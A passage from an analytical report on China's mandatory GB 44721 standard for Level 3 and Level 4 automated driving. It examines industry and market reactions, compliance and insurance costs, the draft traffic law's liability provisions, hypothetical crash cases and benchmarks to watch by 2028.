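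The boundary could become a problem as the carts grow. Pony.ai's Level 4 light truck holds about 18 cubic metres, 2.6 times as much as a mainstream low-speed delivery vehicle, which would therefore hold about 7. A company might build a 12-cubic-metre cart without a cab to avoid the national standard. The national rules proposed in the draft Road Traffic Safety Law should limit weight and speed to prevent this. A cleaning vehicle built on an ordinary truck chassis would probably fall under GB 44721 already.

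### Will trucks scale first?

A broker's note summarised in 中财网's *自动驾驶国标重磅发布 高阶智驾加速商业化* (2026) predicts that automated trucks in enclosed settings will be deployed at scale before passenger vehicles. Low speeds make this plausible. At 30 km/h on dry ground, the truck in the stopping example needs only about 14 metres to stop. A port or mine can also keep the public out and send its own staff to a truck that breaks down.

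The available figures mix vehicles in use, deliveries and plans, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Vehicles | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous haul trucks operating in China | 2,108 | July 2025 |
| Trunk Technology's automated trucks delivered | 1,283 | June 2026 |
| Pony.ai's truck fleet | About 200 | November 2025 |
| Pony.ai's planned fourth-generation heavy trucks | 500 to 1,000 | Within two to three years of August 2026 |
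| Pony.ai's robotaxi target | More than 3,000 | End of 2026 |
| WeRide's Level 4 fleet worldwide | More than 3,000 | August 2026 |

The broker is probably right about enclosed sites, where trucks are well ahead of privately owned Level 3 cars. Nobody can yet buy an approved Level 3 car. But the standard has contributed little to that lead, because a haul truck that never leaves a mine probably needs no approval as a road vehicle. A port truck might need approval only because it crosses a public road between the quay and a warehouse.

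Robotaxis are ahead of driverless heavy trucks on public roads. Pony.ai plans to deploy at most a third as many heavy trucks as its 2026 target for robotaxis, even though it has nearly three years to deploy the trucks. He Xing, who runs the company's truck business, acknowledged in KrASIA's *Pony.ai outlines deployment plans for heavy- and light-duty robotrucks* that heavy trucks face a higher threshold for large-scale deployment than robotaxis.

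Limiting an automated truck to a fixed motorway route simplifies its driving less than limiting it to a fenced site. Developers can prepare the truck for every junction between two depots, but it will still encounter crashes, roadworks and drivers who cut in. It may also cross several provinces with different access rules.

The broker's prediction also gives little indication of where revenue will come from. In its industry overview, Trunk Technology says enclosed sites suit early deployment but forecasts that open roads will bring in more than 85% of revenue from automated commercial vehicles by 2030. Trunk has an interest in a large forecast because it wants investors to buy its shares.

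Fleets of automated light trucks may grow faster than fleets of heavy ones. Pony.ai hopes to have 100,000 light trucks by 2030 and can reuse much of its robotaxi technology, since both run on city streets. In August 2026, its first light trucks were still in road testing, and the company did not yet have approval to run them without a driver.

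## How companies and analysts reacted, and who is expected to gain

Most companies that commented on the August 2026 announcement welcomed it. BYD had helped draft the standard and Momenta had taken part in the discussions, so neither was likely to criticise it.

### A clearer line between assisted and automated driving

He Zhiqi, an executive vice-president of BYD, wrote on 5 August that the core of the standard was to separate assisted driving from automated driving. According to the technology site IT之家, he said a car must tell its user in real time who is driving and when to take over. In his view, the blurred boundary between assisted and automated driving had confused drivers and left no basis for deciding who was responsible after a crash.

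BYD also has a commercial reason to want strict rules. It has already paid to comply, so it benefits when its rivals have to pay too. BYD announced in 凤凰网科技's *比亚迪汽车：深度参与L2辅助驾驶新国标起草工作并首批通过认证* (2026) that it helped draft the Level 2 standard and was among the first companies to be certified under it.

Momenta's vice-president told Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) that the standard set a common safety baseline for market entry, which should help companies plan. A supplier that sells to five carmakers can prepare one core set of evidence for all of them, and an engineer designing a 2028 car knows that competitors will also have to prove that their backup systems work.

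Companies now know what they have to submit, but not exactly how well the car has to drive, because the baseline still gives no single figure for the "competent and attentive driver", as 殷 and 龚 point out.

Pony.ai emphasised that the standard was consistent with the UN's global regulation. Its representative said this consistency would support China's efforts to expand abroad. The company has an interest in this because it plans to run robotaxis in Britain.

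### Driving out weak products

Gu Jianmin, chief technology officer of the French parts supplier Valeo's China business, expects the standard to force carmakers to improve and to result in "survival of the fittest", Yicai Global reports. Momenta's Rao Qing similarly argued in June that stricter rules would drive out bad products and keep good ones. Both companies sell driving technology to carmakers and presumably expect to survive the tougher competition.

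The standard could keep an unsafe car off the market if inspectors refuse to approve it or if the cost of applying deters its maker. Only the inspectors' decision depends on how safe the car is. A small company with a careful system might give up because it can't afford the safety case, while a large company with a mediocre system might pay for consultants and keep trying.

Private buyers can't yet get a Level 3 car, so there are also few Level 3 products to force off the market. Most of the weak systems already on the road are Level 2, which a different standard covers.

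Leapmotor's chief operating officer, Xu Jun, told 葛 and 肖 that the company was pragmatic and would make products that met whatever standard the state issued. Many carmakers probably think the same way. Buyers can't see a more thorough hazard analysis in the showroom as they can a bigger screen, so a company competing on price has little reason to go beyond the minimum. A mandatory standard is useful because it makes such companies reach that minimum.

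### Customers as test subjects

Cui Dongshu, of the China Passenger Car Association, said the standard would curb the use of customers as test subjects. His association belongs to the car dealers' trade body, whose members could more easily sell automated cars if buyers trusted the technology.

Some drivers share his concern. The technology site 快科技 described online comments from people who said carmakers used buyers as free testers, then blamed them for not taking over when a car crashed.

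The site also reported that the standard bans carmakers from using data from customers' everyday driving to improve their systems. MIIT's announcement contains no such ban. It requires tests during development and safety management after the car enters service, which would be hard to do without data from customers' cars. Using a car's recording of a deer crossing the road to improve the next version doesn't make the owner a test subject in any harmful sense. Owners would be test subjects in that sense if the maker sent 50,000 of them an untested function for handling junctions and counted how often they had to brake.

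Most of the complaints concern Level 2. About 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions in August 2026, and about 15 million of those had navigation assistance, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). GB 44721 does not help the owners of these cars. Cui's argument is a good one for Level 3 cars that carmakers have yet to sell.

### Moving responsibility to the manufacturer

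Li Jun of Tsinghua said the industry was leaving behind the model in which the driver bears all the responsibility. He is right that the manufacturer now has to prove its system is safe and keep collecting evidence after the sale. But the manufacturer owes that duty to regulators, and it doesn't by itself determine who has to compensate an injured cyclist.

Ji Xuehong said in Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) that the standard makes the carmaker responsible for crashes the vehicle causes within its operating conditions, and the driver responsible if the driver fails to take over within 10 seconds of a request. MIIT's summary contains neither rule. UN Regulation No. 157 has a similar takeover period, but it is a technical requirement for the car, not a rule about liability.

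Such a rule would also fit badly with the minimal risk manoeuvre. If a driver faints and the car hits a motorcyclist while pulling over, 11 seconds after the takeover request, the system is still driving and may be entirely at fault. Carmakers should not put a 10-second rule in their customer contracts unless they find a legal basis for it.

BYD has already accepted some financial responsibility at Level 2. In May 2026 it announced a one-year safety guarantee for city navigation on two versions of its driver-assistance system. Gasgoo reports that use of BYD's automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after the company introduced a guarantee for it in July 2025, though software improvements and advertising may also have contributed. Carmakers still have a lot to gain from reassuring drivers. A Changan executive said 20.9% of cars had city navigation but use was below 6.3%.

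BYD's guarantee for city driving covers only compliant use, so a driver who takes their hands off the wheel may not be covered. At Level 3, a carmaker's guarantee would have to cover drivers it has told they can stop watching the road.

### What compliance will cost

There is no good public estimate of the cost per model or per car. 快科技 gives the only overall figure, saying that validation through to delivery would take at least a year and probably cost more than 100 million yuan. It attributes this to common industry calculations without naming anyone, and doesn't specify whether the sum covers one model or a company's whole programme.

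Analysts agree more on which costs will rise. Cui expects companies to spend more on development, testing and compliance, but doesn't expect widespread price rises in the short term. Jiang Han of the Pangoal Institution told 刘 that companies would spend more on backup systems, chips and safety cases, and that insurance would cost more because the standard makes responsibility clearer. He expects economies of scale to reduce these costs over time, as BYD's bulk purchasing has done for driver assistance.

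Whether he is right depends on how much of the cost is fixed. If a company spends a fixed amount F on validation, sells N cars and fits extra parts costing v to each, the added cost per car is F/N + v. The table assumes the 100 million yuan figure for F applies to one model, and it uses an invented 5,000 yuan for v.

| Level 3 cars sold | Validation per car | Extra parts per car | Total per car |
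|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 25,000 yuan |
| 50,000 | 2,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 7,000 yuan |
| 500,000 | 200 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 5,200 yuan |

Carmakers that sell many cars can spread the cost of validation so widely that it adds almost nothing to the cost of each car. They save on each car's second steering motor only if the supplier cuts its price. Validation costs can also recur, because major software updates and new parts may require new evidence.

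Parts can become much cheaper, as Pony.ai's truck hardware has. He Xing, the company's truck chief, told 殷 and 龚 that using the same sensors and computers across its vehicles had helped cut costs. This supports Jiang's view, but Pony.ai started from expensive Level 4 equipment, so a maker of Level 3 family cars may not save as much.

Falling car sales weaken Jiang's argument in the short term. Passenger-car sales in July 2026 were 18% lower than a year earlier, according to 中财网. Carmakers will find it harder to spread new fixed costs if they sell fewer cars.

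Pony.ai also disagrees with Jiang about insurance. Xiao Ping, who runs its truck products, said an ordinary light truck costs more than 15,000 yuan a year to insure, and that freight customers could save over 10,000 yuan of that once driverless trucks operate at scale. Both could be right if the customer's premium falls and the manufacturer pays more to insure itself against claims. Pony.ai's saving is a forecast from a company that wants to sell trucks, and Xiao's colleague Sun Lei said the industry had no standard insurance for Level 4. Robotaxi companies have used temporary commercial policies covering 5 million yuan per vehicle, and in some cities they pay into a mutual fund.

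Without an established insurance market, larger carmakers can absorb crash claims more easily. If claims normally cost a carmaker 200 yuan per car each year, a company with 100,000 Level 3 cars would pay 20 million yuan and one with 5,000 would pay 1 million. An additional 5 million yuan claim after a serious crash would raise the larger company's bill for that year by a quarter, but make the smaller company's six times as high.

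### In-house software or a supplier's

Cui predicts that leading companies that develop their own software and have complete simulation and vehicle-testing systems will comply more easily. He expects small and medium-sized carmakers that depend heavily on systems bought from other companies to face much more pressure.

Hualong Securities made the same prediction on 30 June. It said companies would need their own algorithms, large amounts of driving data, simulation, a safety argument and standardised records to comply, and that an algorithm or hardware alone was no longer enough.

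The reasoning is sound, though limited. If a car brakes for no reason under a bridge, a company that wrote the software can examine the code and training data the same day, while one that bought a system it can't inspect has to ask its supplier, which may be handling the same question from several other customers.

But buying software also lets carmakers share costs. Suppose the evidence for a Level 3 model costs 100 million yuan, with 60 million spent on the software and 40 million on the particular car. If ten carmakers buy the same software for one model each, each pays 46 million yuan before the supplier's profit. A small carmaker that develops its own system for one model pays the full 100 million. A large carmaker that uses its own software in ten models also averages 46 million per model, because the saving depends on how many models share the software.

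Momenta is well placed to offer this saving because it has a 65% share among independent suppliers of city driver assistance. Its vice-president told 葛 and 肖 that the standard would better protect leading suppliers with complete testing capabilities from competitors. The market share is limited evidence because it excludes systems that carmakers develop themselves and measures sales of driver assistance, not Level 3 approvals. Momenta still has to show that it can turn its data into a safety case that an inspector accepts.

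The first approvals also suggest that carmakers that buy driving systems won't necessarily lose out to those that develop their own. One of the two approved Level 3 models, the Arcfox Alpha S, uses Huawei's driving system. 经济导报's *智驾L2.9999“话术时代”终结，强制国标即将落地，行业竞争逻辑能否重塑？* (2026), an article on the Level 2 standard, predicts trouble for small carmakers that assemble cars from suppliers' "black box" systems. But it also lists Huawei, which sells its system to carmakers, among the companies with an advantage.

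A broker's note that 中财网 summarised on 12 August predicted that the standard would directly eliminate suppliers that offer only algorithms. That seems too strong, since such a supplier could work with a brake maker and a carmaker that has good test facilities. But it would be in a weak position if none of its partners knew how to connect their separate evidence.

The carmakers most at risk are those that sell few cars, use several suppliers and have nobody who can question the suppliers' work. A small carmaker that uses one established supplier, and can see its test data, may do better than a medium-sized rival that develops everything itself. But the small carmaker will have less bargaining power, because a supplier with 65% of the market can charge for the documents its customers need.

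Lidar and radar makers could also gain, even without a mandate to use their sensors. Counterpoint analyst Li (2026) argues in *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving* that strict requirements on fault tolerance and detection range favour a mix of sensors over cameras alone. XPeng emphasises that the text does not require lidar. Both can be right, because a standard can allow camera-only cars and still make them harder to approve.

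### Brokers' notes and share prices

Investors quickly bought shares in companies connected with automated driving. The table shows how much their share prices had risen at different times on 5 August, the day after the announcement. The figures come from 财闻's *自动驾驶首部强标将打开仿真赛道 五一视界盘中涨超9%* (2026), another report by 财闻, and 每日经济新闻.

| Hong Kong share or fund | Main business or holdings | Rise | Time |
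|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Shibao | Steering systems | 12.15% | About 11:00 |
| Minieye | Driver assistance | 9.9% | About 11:00 |
| 51World | Simulation | 7.53% | About 12:00 |
| Hesai | Lidar | 3.44% | About 11:00 |
| Baidu | Internet services and robotaxis | 1.54% | 10:37 |
| Hang Seng Tech fund | Technology companies | 0.98% | 10:37 |

Some of these rises make sense, because Level 3 cars need backup steering and every applicant has to run simulations. But Baidu, which helped draft the standard and runs one of China's largest robotaxi services, rose only about half a percentage point more than the technology fund. The electrolyte maker Tianci Materials gained 4.39% the same morning, although the standard has no obvious connection to battery chemicals.

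In mainland China, several shares rose by the maximum allowed in one day, including those of Zhejiang Shibao and the taxi company Dazhong Transportation, the business news service 第一财经 reported. The whole market was also recovering. Turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen rose by 446 billion yuan, or about 20%, from the day before to 2.66 trillion yuan, 21世纪经济报道 reported.

Another possible cause was the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers' launch, on 5 August, of a council to develop the automated driving industry. 金融界's *A股智能驾驶板块多股涨停，自动驾驶强制国标明年实施，高阶智驾发展迎来拐点* (2026) mentions both events to explain further gains on 6 August. Cuiwei, a company best known for its Beijing department stores, was one of that day's biggest risers. This suggests that investors were acting more on enthusiasm for automated driving than on a careful assessment of which companies can write a safety case.

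The announcement also contained little that was new to investors, because the approval draft had been public since June with the same starting date. Anyone buying on 5 August could not yet read the final text and was mainly responding to confirmation that the standard would go ahead.

Shares across the industry, by contrast, fell after the June draft. From 22 to 26 June, the car sector fell 7.74%, compared with 1.48% for the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies. Passenger-car makers fell 10.46%. Hualong Securities, which reported these figures, kept its positive rating on the industry. The falls cannot be confidently attributed to the standard, because passenger-car sales in the previous week were 29% lower than a year earlier. Share-price moves in August may also have had other causes.

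Brokers' views were more consistent than the market's reaction. CSC Financial called 2026 a turning point from competition over features to commercial use under formal rules, according to 财闻. Huajin Securities expected more cars to offer advanced driving functions, partly because carmakers were adding city navigation to models costing 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Those additions are a reason to expect more Level 2 sales regardless of what happens to GB 44721.

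A note reported by 中财网 on 15 August named Xiaomi, XPeng, Li Auto, BYD and Geely as likely to gain, along with the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute, which could benefit from demand for tests. The case for testing companies is the strongest, because they earn fees whether or not the applicants' cars sell well. Their gains will depend on how many models are submitted and how many engineers they have to inspect them. Carmakers will benefit from approval only if customers pay for the function.

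### The case against the standard

No small carmaker or consumer group appears to have publicly opposed the standard, but that is weak evidence that they all support it. Carmakers need MIIT's approval to sell their models, so they have good reason to keep complaints private.

A small carmaker could make a strong case that the standard puts it at a disadvantage. It has to pay for much the same validation as a company selling a hundred times as many cars. It also has less experience of what inspectors will accept, so the vague wording that Sidley's lawyers criticised is a bigger problem for it. It may spend its whole budget on the wrong tests, while a large company can collect extra evidence to be safe. If it withdraws, buyers will have one less company to choose from and will possibly miss out on a better idea.

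A smaller company could also point out that its larger rivals helped write the rules. Chi lists all five carmakers in the 15 August note among the drafting bodies. This doesn't prove that they designed the standard to exclude anyone, since the list includes much of the industry. But Momenta welcomes a higher barrier to entry, so a smaller company has reason to ask how much of that barrier improves safety.

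To help small companies, MIIT could reduce duplicated work by letting a supplier submit the evidence about its software once. Each carmaker would then have to prove only that the software worked safely with its own sensors, brakes and displays. Inspectors would need to review the shared evidence again whenever the supplier changed the software, but the supplier's customers would no longer each have to explain the same code. Lowering the safety requirement for small companies would be a bad answer, because their cars can injure pedestrians just as badly.

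Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen all helped draft the standard through their Chinese companies, which Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Chi showed equal treatment. Foreign carmakers could still complain about the cost of adapting their cars to Chinese roads, and SESEC has already warned European companies about local requirements and the short timetable. A foreign brand that sells 10,000 Level 3 cars in China has few cars over which to spread its costs, just as a small Chinese brand does, even if its parent company sells millions elsewhere.

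Car buyers also have reasons for doubt. Chi lists vehicle makers, technology companies, parts suppliers and testing institutions as drafting bodies, but no consumer organisation. Buyers will pay for the backup systems but may not be able to read the safety case that explains them.

Buyers may also get conflicting advice about what they have bought. The telecoms news site 飞象网 welcomed the standard as a way to rebuild trust, but told drivers of compliant Level 3 cars that they still couldn't completely stop watching the road. If that were true, they would be paying for Level 3 while still doing much of the work of a Level 2 driver. A company that won't tell customers they may look away while the system is active shouldn't sell it as Level 3.

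## What approval allows, and what large-scale deployment still needs

A carmaker that gets type approval for a Level 3 saloon in July 2027 may build and sell the car. The approval doesn't by itself entitle the buyer to read email while the car drives itself on the motorway, and it doesn't determine who pays if the car hits somebody.

| Question | Does GB 44721 settle it? | What else decides it |
|---|---|---|
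| May the carmaker build and sell the model? | Mostly, through type approval | Other mandatory standards and, if the draft traffic law passes, a traffic-rules test |
| May people use the system on public roads? | No | Pilot permits and local rules now, the draft traffic law later |
| Who answers for a traffic violation? | No | A traffic law written for human drivers, which the draft would change |
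| Who compensates an injured person? | No, but it may help to show a defect | The Civil Code, the traffic law and the courts |
| How does insurance work? | No | Rules that the State Council, China's cabinet, would have to write |
| May the vehicle carry paying passengers or freight? | No | Transport licences and city rules |

The 2023 pilot already treats approval and road use as separate steps. A model must first be approved, and may then drive only in limited areas, as Han Kun explains. MIIT's August announcement does not make clear whether models approved under the new standard will need to follow the same two steps.

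Transport permission is also separate. In October 2026 the Ministry of Transport published guidance that includes the supervision of automated passenger and freight services, but the guidance doesn't authorise anyone to run such a service.

### The draft traffic law

The current Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004 and assumes that a person is driving. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that existing liability rules are based on the driver, manual driving and the driver's fault. He said it was not appropriate to hold the driver liable when the system was driving.

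A draft revision would add a chapter on automated vehicles, articles 95 to 103. This would be the first time China has addressed the technology in national law, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*. 法治日报 reports that the drafters aimed to balance road safety with the industry's development.

None of this is in force. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, gave the draft its first reading on 25 August 2026, published it on 28 August and took comments until 26 September. It was still a draft on 21 November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, and nothing published by early December shows that it has passed. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, and the start date in this draft is blank.

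### The traffic-rules test

Under Article 96, when a maker applies for permission to produce an automated vehicle, the vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules. Imported vehicles would face the same requirement. After registration, the user could switch on the automated driving system within its operating conditions.

That right to use the system may matter more to carmakers than anything else in the chapter. A family in Chengdu could use a Level 3 motorway system without joining a pilot, if the maker had designed it for those roads. It is less clear whether a city could still close some of its roads to automated driving.

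A separate mandatory standard would set out how to do the test. The draft went out for public comment on 3 September 2026, with a proposed start date 12 months after publication. If the final version is published in March 2027, it would take effect in March 2028, eight months after GB 44721. A model approved during those eight months might never have to take the test, because the nine articles don't mention vehicles already approved. If the law takes effect before the standard, companies may have to pass a test that has no official method yet.

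Much of the test will probably overlap with the track tests for GB 44721, so carmakers should ask whether one set of runs can count for both.

A car can also obey the rules and still drive badly. For example, it might block the road for an hour behind a broken-down lorry because it may not cross a solid line. The test method should allow for cases like this. Otherwise, cars that get stuck will score well.

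The draft law would fine testing bodies 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for false results. The authorities could also suspend the affected software version, which would cost the carmaker far more than the fine.

### Violations while the system is driving

If a car runs a red light with the system active, Article 97 would make its manufacturer or importer go through the penalty process. *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, words this more vaguely than the Chinese, as "handle the matter". A company that believes the violation had nothing to do with the system would have to prove it. That seems fair, because the company can interpret the car's data and the owner usually can't.

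The fine for an ordinary violation would be 50 to 200 yuan, a trivial amount for a carmaker. But software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cars. Suppose the speed limit on a motorway drops from 100 to 80 km/h, and the system misses the new signs because it relies on an old map. If 50,000 cars each pass one speed camera before the carmaker corrects the map, the carmaker will have to handle 50,000 cases and pay up to 10 million yuan in fines.

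A company also has no driving licence, so it can't receive penalty points as a human driver would. Article 103 leaves the procedure for these violations to the Ministry of Public Security and other departments, which will have to decide what replaces the points.

### Crash data and the power to suspend a system

After a crash with the system active, Article 98 would let the police obtain the vehicle's data and send it to a qualified institution for analysis. Article 100 would require manufacturers to supply data for investigations. An importer would have to appoint a capable organisation in China to do this.

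The police should copy the data from the car's recorder as well as asking the company for its data, since the company may be trying to avoid blame. They already have some technical guidance in T/CTS 30-2025, a voluntary standard on investigating crashes involving vehicles at Level 3 and above.

Article 101 contains the strongest sanction in the chapter. The Ministry of Public Security and other departments would assess the risks of automated driving functions, and the authorities could order a company to suspend or stop the use of a dangerous system. They could also require recalls, repairs, refunds and compensation.

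Such a power makes sense when every car of a model may have the same fault. But the article sets no threshold for using it, and a robotaxi company could lose all its revenue at once because its cars misjudge one kind of junction. The authorities should suspend automated driving only on the affected roads, at the affected speeds or in the affected weather, where that is enough to remove the danger.

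### Insurance

Article 99 would extend compulsory crash insurance to automated vehicles and encourage manufacturers and owners to buy commercial cover as well. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) lists insurance among the chapter's main subjects, but Article 99 leaves the details to the State Council, including who buys the compulsory policy and whether the insurer can recover its payouts from the carmaker.

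Cui Dongshu told 人民日报海外版 that the standard's safety benchmark would help remove insurers' concerns. Some insurers may offer cover as a result, but they need to know how often the cars crash and how much the claims cost in order to price it, and the standard doesn't include those figures.

Insurers will need time to collect that information. If 5,000 Level 3 cars produced 50 injury claims in a year, the underlying average could be anywhere from about 37 to 66 (at 95% confidence), so a premium based on 50 claims might be about a quarter too low. Insurers don't yet have even this much evidence about private use.

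The State Council could require the insurer to pay injured people first and argue with the carmaker afterwards, as Britain did in its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Otherwise an injured cyclist might have to wait for compensation while the two companies dispute what a software log shows.

### The Supreme People's Court opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) describes it as the court's first guidelines specifically on such disputes. Article 11 of the opinion covers compensation for crashes.

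Judges are to apply the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, as they do for other vehicles. If a defect in the vehicle caused the crash, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer or seller. If a defect and a driver's mistake together cause an injury while driver assistance is in use, the injured person can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each side pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court can't determine the shares.

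The opinion doesn't create a special liability for automated driving. The summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* mentions the rule on combined causes only for driver assistance, although Level 3 takeovers could raise the same problem. A court could probably still apply Article 1172 to those takeovers, since the article is a general rule.

Proving a defect may also be hard. A witness can see that a driver was on the phone, but an injured person may need an expert to show why software did not respond to a stationary van. The court's power to order companies to hand over their records will help only if somebody independent can interpret them.

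Liability is simpler for Level 2. In February 2026, China's top court released a guiding case in which a driver who had used driver assistance and left the driver's seat remained liable, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

### Does the driver take the blame after ten seconds?

Neither the court opinion nor the draft law supports Ji Xuehong's claim in Economic Information Daily that a driver who fails to take over within 10 seconds is to blame. The opinion refers judges to the Civil Code and the traffic law, and its article on crashes, as summarised, contains no time limit. Under Article 97 of the draft, responsibility for a violation depends on whether the system was active, with no exception after 10 seconds. His view that the carmaker is responsible when the system is within its operating conditions is closer to the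 draft law, but Article 97 covers violations, not compensation.

Ji may have mistaken a rule about the car, like the one in UN Regulation No. 157, for a rule about the driver. A technical standard can require a car to warn the driver, keep control while it waits and pull over if nobody takes the wheel. A car that doesn't do this may be legally defective, because China's Product Quality Law has long treated failure to meet a mandatory safety standard as a defect. 飞象网 expects the standard to serve as technical evidence in disputes.

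A standard can't determine how two people should share a loss, or whether a man who fainted was at fault. Type approval doesn't prove that a particular car was free of defects either. A car whose model was approved in 2027 may crash in 2029 because a garage fitted a camera badly or an update introduced a fault.

### One crash, before and during a takeover

In a hypothetical case, a Level 3 car travels on a motorway at 80 km/h with the system active while the woman in the driver's seat watches a film. The software fails to recognise a van at the back of a queue, and the car hits it. The van driver's losses come to 600,000 yuan, and compulsory insurance pays the first 200,000.

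Under the draft law, the carmaker would be responsible for the violation. The remaining 400,000 yuan falls under Article 91, which makes the party at fault pay when two motor vehicles collide. The van driver did nothing wrong, but the article doesn't specify whether the other "party" is the car's owner, the woman or the carmaker. He could instead claim from the carmaker by proving that the software was defective. In practice, the owner's commercial insurer might pay him and then try to recover the money from the carmaker.

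If the car had hit a pedestrian who was not at fault, the vehicle's side would have to pay even without proof of a defect. If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it would pay at most 10%, or 40,000 of the 400,000 yuan.

The film raises another problem because the draft bans drivers from watching videos. Beijing News reports a fine of 200 to 500 yuan and a possible three-month licence suspension if this causes a crash. A Level 3 user isn't driving while the system is active, so the ban probably shouldn't apply to her. The nine articles don't explicitly exempt her, and the legislature should add an exemption before the law passes.

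Suppose the car's front radar fails 200 metres from the queue, and the system asks her to take over. At 80 km/h, she has nine seconds before the car reaches the van.

- **She doesn't respond, and the car hits the van.** The system was still driving, so the carmaker would answer for the violation. Even Ji's rule wouldn't blame her, because 10 seconds hadn't passed. The car should also have braked by itself, since it needed only about 62 metres to stop at a gentle 4 metres per second squared.
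- **She takes the wheel after six seconds and brakes a second later.** Braking at 5 metres per second squared, she hits the van at about 25 km/h. The system was off at that moment, so the draft would treat the car as an ordinary one and the police would probably begin with her. But a court could find that the system was defective because it didn't slow down before handing over. If it held the carmaker 70% responsible, the carmaker would pay 280,000 yuan of the 400,000 and she would pay 120,000.

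In a third version, the request comes 300 metres before the queue and she is asleep. After 10 seconds the car has 78 metres left. It begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, finds no gap in the next lane and stops 16 metres short of the van. A lorry then hits the car from behind, and the lorry driver is hurt.

Under Ji's rule, the sleeping woman would be to blame. Under the draft, the carmaker would answer for any violation by the car, because the system was active throughout. A court dividing the compensation would also consider whether the lorry was following too closely, whether the car should have detected that she was asleep, and why she was asleep. She might well bear part of the loss if she had reclined her seat and ignored earlier warnings, but it would be hard to call her careless if she had suddenly lost consciousness.

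The outcome of any of these cases could depend on the recorder's timing. If its clock were off by a second, an expert might conclude that the woman was driving when in fact the system was still in control.

### Will the standard speed up deployment?

Clear entry rules should help deployment, because from July 2027 any carmaker will be able to see what it has to submit. So far carmakers have had to join a selective pilot to get a Level 3 model approved. Cui told 人民日报海外版 that the standard would remove institutional barriers to commercial use of Level 3 and Level 4. MIIT also expects its next steps, including supporting standards for test methods and safety incident data, to speed up large-scale use.

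The industry plan that nine central agencies issued on 10 September 2026 is stronger evidence of government support. Its goals for 2030 are large-scale use of vehicles with automated driving, and high automation on motorways, urban expressways and some city streets. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport both signed it, which matters because MIIT can't change traffic law or grant transport licences by itself.

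The plan doesn't seem to define "large-scale" with a number. It does set targets for new energy vehicles, which are to make up 70% of new passenger-car sales and 40% of new commercial-vehicle sales by 2030, according to Global Times. Without a similar figure for automated driving, officials could say the goal has been met at 100,000 vehicles or at 10 million.

China has also missed a target like this before. In February 2020, 11 ministries issued a strategy that aimed for large-scale production of Level 3 cars by 2025, as Han Kun notes. By the end of 2025, two models had conditional permits, and private buyers could get neither. The strategy also aimed for Level 4 vehicles to be on the market in specific settings by 2025. China came closer to that goal, since robotaxis were already carrying passengers in several cities.

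赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) attribute the remaining difficulty partly to laws that lag behind the technology, weak tools for supervision and uneven enforcement between regions. They also mention the cost of complying with data rules. Changan and the chip maker Horizon Robotics supported their research, and both would gain from faster legislation. But the industry plan also calls for changes to the rules on vehicle approval, traffic safety, road transport, mapping and insurance, so the government evidently agrees that much of the law is unfinished.

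Limited operating conditions will hold back demand even after the law changes. For example, a commuter might have a 40-minute drive that includes 15 minutes on a motorway where her Level 3 system works. If rain and roadworks rule it out a fifth of the time, she can use it for an average of 12 minutes per trip, or 96 hours over 240 working days with two trips a day. If she paid 20,000 yuan for the system and keeps the car for five years, each hour of use costs her about 42 yuan. Some people would gladly pay that, but a neighbour who commutes on city streets would pay the same price and be unable to use the system on the commute.

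Experience with Level 2 can support either side. Global Times reports that 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026, and millions of buyers are therefore used to letting a car steer. But 飞象网 describes many driving functions as widely installed and little used, and the Changan executive's figures for city navigation also suggest low use. People might use Level 3 more because they wouldn't have to watch it constantly. Zheng thinks the draft law's rule on violations would also reassure buyers.

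The standard will probably lead to more approved models well before large-scale use. The traffic law seems the bigger obstacle for privately owned cars. If it passes in 2027 and the rules on tests, violations and insurance follow within a year, large-scale use of Level 3 on motorways by 2030 looks achievable. If the law is delayed much longer, carmakers may have approved cars whose main feature most customers can't legally use.

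### What to look for by mid-2028

By mid-2028 the standard will have applied to new models for a year. The thresholds in the table are judgements, but they are specific enough to check.

| What to check | Result that would support the forecast | Result that would support the doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | In force, with rules on tests, violations and insurance | Still a draft, or in force without those rules |
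| Level 3 models that private owners can use | At least 10, from five or more carmakers | Three or fewer |
| Operating conditions | Lane changes at up to 120 km/h on most motorways | One lane at up to 80 km/h on listed roads |
| Actual use | Over a third of owners' motorway driving | Under a tenth |
| Robotaxis | Approved models with ordinary transport licences in at least five cities | Nearly all still on trial permits |
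| Insurance | Several insurers offer standard policies | Companies still negotiate special cover |

The number of robotaxis is a weaker test. Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2030 implies about 84,000 robotaxis worldwide by mid-2028, if the fleet grows at a constant rate from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. Chinese companies could add many of those by expanding on city permits or abroad, and the standard would have little to do with either. More sales of Level 2 cars wouldn't support the forecast at all.

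Approval times would better indicate the standard's own effect. MIIT and its partners chose the pilot groups in June 2024 and approved the first two models 18 months later. If carmakers applying in late 2027 typically get an answer within six to nine months, the standard has probably made approval faster. If they wait longer than the pilot companies did, clear rules haven't been enough to speed up approval.
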